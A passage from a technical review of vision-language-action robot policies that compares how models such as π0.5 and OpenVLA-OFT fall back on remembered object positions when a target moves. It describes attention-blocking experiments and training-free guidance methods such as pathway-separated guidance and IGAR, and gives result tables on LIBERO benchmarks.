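*RA-DP* (2025) starts from the same split of the score under Bayes' rule but replaces the learned likelihood with a hand-written loss, such as a penalty for coming close to a moving obstacle. The gradient of that loss steers the action while the robot moves, with no further training. Ye, Yang and colleagues chose this method because they think classifier-free guidance fails on conditions absent from training, such as new combinations of objects. The real-robot tasks that stayed at zero without demonstrations and the test with recombined goals both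 fit that view. A hand-written loss can handle a new obstacle or target position, but to make the robot obey a new sentence, a builder would first have to turn the sentence into such a loss.

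## Amplifying only the useful part of the goal's influence

A policy can depend heavily on its goal and still respond to it wrongly. After the soup had been moved, π0.5 reached for its old place. Zhang and colleagues call this an instruction shortcut, in which the arm goes to where the requested object was in training, even if it has since moved. Under the scene shortcut, by contrast, the instruction has little effect on where the arm goes.

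A changed-goal test can easily miss the instruction shortcut. If every object stands at its training place, recalling the place and finding the object lead to the same grasp, so the policy passes. To catch the shortcut, a builder has to move the requested object as well. Even then, a single failure may fit either shortcut. When Zhou and colleagues removed the salad dressing from a LIBERO scene, the policy still reached for the empty spot. It may have recalled the spot from the words "salad dressing" or from the look of the scene, since both were paired with that spot in training.

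### Which policies take which shortcut

Zhang and colleagues tested six VLAs trained on LIBERO's Object suite, where each task's target stands at one of two fixed positions. To separate the two shortcuts, they kept the scene but asked for a different object in it. They chose five pairs of scene and instruction in which the scene's usual target, the requested object's position in training and the requested object itself were in three different spots. The table shows the number of episodes by where the gripper first closed.

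| Model | Episodes | Scene's usual target | Requested object's training place | Requested object | Elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| TurboVLA | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| SmolVLA | 200 | 167 | 30 | 0 | 3 |
| π0 | 200 | 0 | 197 | 0 | 3 |
| π0-FAST | 200 | 3 | 191 | 0 | 6 |
| π0.5 | 200 | 36 | 157 | 2 | 5 |

OpenVLA-OFT, SmolVLA and TurboVLA (a small model built for speed) relied on the scene shortcut. π0, π0.5 and π0-FAST (a version of π0 that outputs actions as tokens) relied on the instruction shortcut. Only 2 of the 1,000 grasps were of the requested object.

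The π0.5 result conflicts with that of Jiang and colleagues, whose π0.5 mostly went to the old target after the instruction changed. The choice of scenes may explain part of the difference. Because the suite has only two target positions, the old and new objects can have the same position in training, in which case the instruction shortcut also takes the arm to the old target. In the other scenes, the shortcut should have taken the arm to a third object, but Jiang and colleagues recorded almost no such movements. The two teams may have used different fine-tuned versions of the model, so a builder should run the test on the checkpoint they plan to use.

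In a second test, Zhang and colleagues swapped the positions of the requested object and another object but kept the original instruction. π0.5 reached the requested object in 42 of 200 episodes. The other five policies never reached it, and closed the gripper at its original position in 796 of 800 episodes.

### Familiar movements, adjusted by sight

Chen and colleagues, who trained π0.5 on mirrored scenes, found that most of its failures look like competent performances of the wrong task. They labelled 381 runs with altered instructions or layouts. The policy followed a movement it knew from training in 69 per cent and moved incoherently in only 4 per cent. GR00T N1.7 followed a familiar movement in 73 per cent.

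When the team shifted the target by 10 centimetres, π0.5 usually adjusted and followed it, so these movements are not blind replays. But in all nine trials where the team swapped two objects and then shifted them, the arm tracked the wrong object, the one now near the target's old position. The policy seems to choose roughly where to go from memory and use its cameras to correct the approach. Zhang and colleagues' measurements fit this account, since the action tokens attended less to the requested object the farther the gripper was from it.

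Chen and colleagues tested whether the policy's internal state determines its choice by overwriting that state during a run. Each time π0.5 chose an action, they replaced its stored encoding of the images and instruction with one from the start of another task. The arm ended up nearer the other task's object in 109 of 200 runs, compared with none of 200 without the replacement. It never completed the other task, which is unsurprising because the policy could no longer see its own scene. Because the replacement included the other task's images, the experiment doesn't show how much of the effect came from the instruction.

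### Blocking one route at a time

A policy that reaches for an object's old location may have lost the ability to locate the object, or it may locate the object but not act on that information. Zhang and colleagues first measured attention from the object's name to the part of the image showing the moved object. In π0.5, this attention was 6.4 times the image average, but only 1.3 times when the instruction named something else. In π0, it was 0.8 times the average. All the π models build on PaliGemma, a vision-language model that also attends to the moved object. π0 and π0-FAST had lost this ability before LIBERO fine-tuning began, while π0.5 had kept it.

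Attention alone doesn't show that π0.5 uses this information, so the team intervened on the two routes by which an instruction can reach the action:

- On the image route, the image tokens read the instruction, and the action tokens then read the image tokens.
- On the direct route, the action tokens read the instruction tokens themselves.

They blocked each route by masking attention in every layer, and left the images and instruction unchanged. The table shows the results for π0.5 over 200 episodes with moved targets.

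| Route blocked | Reached moved object | Went to its old place | Completed task |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29 | 119 | 15 |
| Image route | 0 | 112 | 5 |
| Direct route | 64 | 61 | 81 |
| Both | 4 | 86 | 8 |

Blocking the image route eliminated the reaches to moved objects, and blocking the direct route more than doubled them. π0.5 therefore does use information about where the object is, but the direct route often overrides it. The count of reaches excludes grasps in two of the five tasks, because the object had moved to a spot where another task's target stood in training and the arm could have gone there from memory. This exclusion is why completed tasks outnumber reaches when the direct route is blocked.

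In the original scenes, π0.5 reached the object in 199 of 200 episodes with the direct route blocked. In a repeat of the experiment in those scenes, it reached the object in 213 of 250 episodes with the image route blocked. Either route can usually guide the arm when the object is in its familiar place. The two routes never conflict in the demonstrations, so the imitation loss does not favor the image route.

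The team also fed the direct route a different instruction from the one the image tokens read. On the orange-juice task, when the action tokens read the instruction for another object, 16 of 50 first grasps went to where that object had been in training. None went there when the action tokens read the original instruction or no instruction. This is good evidence that the direct route carries locations remembered from training.

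The two routes overlap, because π0.5's instruction tokens have already read the images before the action tokens read the instruction tokens. *Causal Analysis of Robot Foundation Models Enables Efficiency Gains* describes copying internal activations from a run with one target into a run with another. Activations at π0.5's image tokens carried the target's location, which supports the image route. Activations at its later text tokens also carried the location, so blocking the direct route probably discards some useful information about the current scene.

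When Shi and colleagues stopped π0.5's action tokens from reading any text, success on LIBERO's long tasks fell from 93.5 to 39.0 per cent, though it barely changed on the other three suites. The text included a token that opens the sequence and a newline token as well as the instruction. Hiding only the instruction lowered success by an average of 1.3 points across the four suites, so most of the drop on long tasks probably came from losing the other tokens. The result therefore doesn't seem to rule out blocking the direct route in longer tasks.

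### Pathway-separated guidance

Zhang and colleagues turned the two blocks into a guidance method for flow policies. At each denoising step, the model predicts the velocity three times from the same noisy action:

- $v$ is the ordinary prediction.
- $v^{-\text{img}}$ is the prediction when the main camera's image tokens can't read the nouns in the instruction.
- $v^{-\text{dir}}$ is the prediction when the action tokens can't read the instruction.

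The differences measure what each route contributes, and the method adjusts them separately:

$$v_g = v - v^{-\text{img}}, \qquad v_d = v - v^{-\text{dir}}, \qquad \tilde v = v + a\,v_g - b\,v_d.$$

The weight $a$ amplifies the image route's effect, and $b$ suppresses the direct route's effect. The team uses $a = 5$ and $b = 1$, and this value of $b$ removes the direct effect entirely. The formula changes only the six numbers that describe the arm's motion, not the gripper's opening and closing.

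Suppose the soup stood at −1 in training and now stands at +1, and that the policy would stay at 0 without an instruction. Treat the velocities as moves along this line. If the image route adds +0.1 and the direct route −0.6, the ordinary policy moves to −0.5, towards the old place. Ordinary guidance at a scale of 1.5 gives $1.5 \times (-0.5) = -0.75$, which is further in the wrong direction. Pathway-separated guidance gives

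$$-0.5 + 5 \times 0.1 - (-0.6) = +0.6,$$

which is towards the soup. When the two effects simply add up, as they do here, ordinary guidance at 1.5 is the same formula with $a = 0.5$ and $b = -0.5$, so it amplifies the shortcut as much as the useful signal.

The method needs no training or object coordinates, but it requires a second pass over the images and instruction for each action chunk, and three passes through the action layers at each denoising step instead of one. Producing a chunk took about 0.25 seconds on one graphics card, compared with 0.15 to 0.17 seconds for the released policy and 0.24 seconds for Fang and colleagues' training-free guidance.

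### Gains and failures on moved objects

On the Object suite of LIBERO-PRO with moved objects, π0.5's rate of reaching the requested object rose from 22.0 to 52.6 per cent, and its success rate rose from 16.6 to 40.8 per cent. On the original LIBERO tasks, success fell from 96.7 to 95.2 per cent over 2,000 runs, with the largest losses on the Spatial suite (2.6 points) and the Long suite (2.4 points). Fang and colleagues' guidance lowered success on the original tasks to 87.7 per cent. On LIBERO-Plus scenes with altered layouts, success fell from 85.8 to 82.5 per cent.

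The team chose the weights on eleven development tasks, and some of those runs are also in the test set. Runs that shared neither a task nor a starting state with the development runs give a better estimate of performance on new tasks. On those runs, the rate of reaching the object rose from 18.2 to 42.5 per cent and the success rate from 13.9 to 28.2 per cent. The method isn't very sensitive to $a$. In a separate set of 200 runs, it reached the object 98 times at $a = 1$ and 107 times at $a = 8$, against 42 for the released policy.

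The average combines very different results for different objects. The next table gives the percentage of 50 trials in which π0.5 reached each moved object. The last column is for the residual-steering model, which had extra training.

| Object | Released π0.5 | Pathway-separated guidance | Residual steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cream cheese | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Butter | 50 | 100 | 100 |
| Alphabet soup | 42 | 84 | 98 |
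| Orange juice | 28 | 100 | 94 |
| Milk | 0 | 92 | 100 |
| Chocolate pudding | 0 | 48 | 0 |
| Tomato sauce | 0 | 2 | 100 |
| BBQ sauce | 0 | 0 | 98 |
| Salad dressing | 0 | 0 | 98 |
| Ketchup | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Amplification didn't help with the BBQ sauce because the policy couldn't match the name to the object. In all ten frames the team checked, π0.5 paid less attention to the sauce when given its name than when given another object's name. The image route's effect did not point reliably towards the sauce, so multiplying it by five gave the arm no useful direction. π0 has the same problem with nearly every object, and the method raised its reaches from 0 to only 6 in 500 episodes, with no successes. Residual steering reached the BBQ sauce in 98 per cent of trials, so training can fix some failures that guidance on the released model can't.

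The effect is also weaker when the target is far from its training place. In LIBERO-Goal scenes where that distance was more than 30 centimetres, the rate of reaching the target rose from 24 to 50 per cent. Replacing the image route's effect with a push in the object's true direction raised it to 81 per cent, so the policy's own signal was too weak or too inaccurate for many of these moves. Success in these scenes rose only from 6 to 13 per cent. The arm also reached the orange juice every time but succeeded in only 14 per cent of trials, so reaching an object isn't enough to complete the task.

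The gains were smaller when the instruction changed and the scene stayed the same. On LIBERO-PRO's new instructions, the success rate rose from 29.6 to 34.3 per cent. On three suites of LIBERO-CF, it rose from 12.3 to 18.2 per cent, about the same as with ordinary guidance (17.9 per cent).

### Comparison with trained methods

Chen and colleagues address the same failure through training, using mirrored scenes. Their tests, like Zhang and colleagues', used the released π0.5 on the same moved-object benchmark. The two groups' baseline scores differ by less than 2 points on each suite, so a rough comparison is reasonable. The table gives success rates in per cent.

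| Method | Object | Goal | Spatial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Released π0.5 | 16.6 | 33.2 | 45.2 |
| Pathway-separated guidance | 40.8 | 40.8 | 52.4 |
| Residual steering | 54.8 | 30.2 | 53.2 |
| APT | 10.6 | 7.2 | 38.6 |
| Mirrored scenes, all weights trained | 40.8 | 35.8 | 72.8 |
| Mirrored scenes, language model frozen | 70.8 | 55.5 | 74.4 |

Pathway-separated guidance averages 44.7 per cent without training, close to residual steering's 46.1. The best results come from training on mirrored scenes with the language model frozen. A model trained the same way on the original scenes scored 38.3, 41.3 and 52.7, so part of that lead comes from the freezing. APT did poorly on moved objects, but it uses a different vision-language model, so the table doesn't show whether its training method caused this.

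In Chen and colleagues' 381 probes, training on mirrored scenes also reduced the share of runs that fell back on familiar movements from 69 to 47 per cent, though the two models also differed in which weights the team trained. Guidance is the more practical choice when a builder can't retrain a policy or record new scenes. Nobody has yet combined guidance with training on mirrored scenes.

Pathway-separated guidance also requires a model whose image tokens can attend to the instruction. In OpenVLA, MolmoAct2 and MolmoBot, the image tokens come before the instruction and can't attend to it, so the image route doesn't exist and $v_g$ is zero. When Shi and colleagues blocked OpenVLA's action tokens from attending to the prompt, success fell to zero on all four LIBERO suites. Zhang and colleagues tested only in simulation, with one robot arm.

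### Shifting attention towards the instruction

Another way to strengthen the goal without training is to change the attention weights themselves. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Restoring Linguistic Grounding in VLA Models via Train-Free Attention Recalibration*, propose a method called IGAR. It targets attention sinks, tokens that attract a lot of attention whatever the task. At each forward pass it does the following:

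1. It flags as sinks the tokens with extreme values in a few of the network's features.
2. It selects attention heads that look at the images but aren't dominated by image sinks.
3. In those heads, it multiplies the attention on text sinks by 0.6 and shares the freed attention among the other text tokens, in proportion to what they already receive.

Suppose a head gives 80 per cent of its attention to the images, 15 per cent to a text sink and 5 per cent to the remaining instruction words. The method moves attention from the sink to the words, leaving the sink with 9 per cent and the words with 11, while the images still have 80. The paper attributes the instruction's loss of attention to the images, but its equations take attention only from other text.

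The team tested IGAR on π0, π0.5 and OpenVLA-OFT with instructions that were impossible in the scene, such as asking for a white bowl when the only bowls were black. Their score is the success rate under the valid instruction minus the success rate under the impossible one. They report that IGAR greatly reduced completion of the original task under impossible instructions and preserved ordinary performance across 30 LIBERO tasks, and that a real arm also stopped. Stopping is useful for safety, but the test includes no alternative object, so it can't show whether the arm would go to a new one.

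IGAR may also strengthen the wrong route. It changes attention only at positions after the images, so in π0.5 it affects how the action tokens read the instruction but not how the image tokens read it. Zhang and colleagues found the instruction shortcut in this direct route from the instruction to the action tokens. If the action tokens attend more to the word "soup", the arm could go to the soup's old place more reliably. IGAR's benchmark keeps every object where it was, so it would not reveal this problem, and anyone who tries the method should also test it with moved objects.
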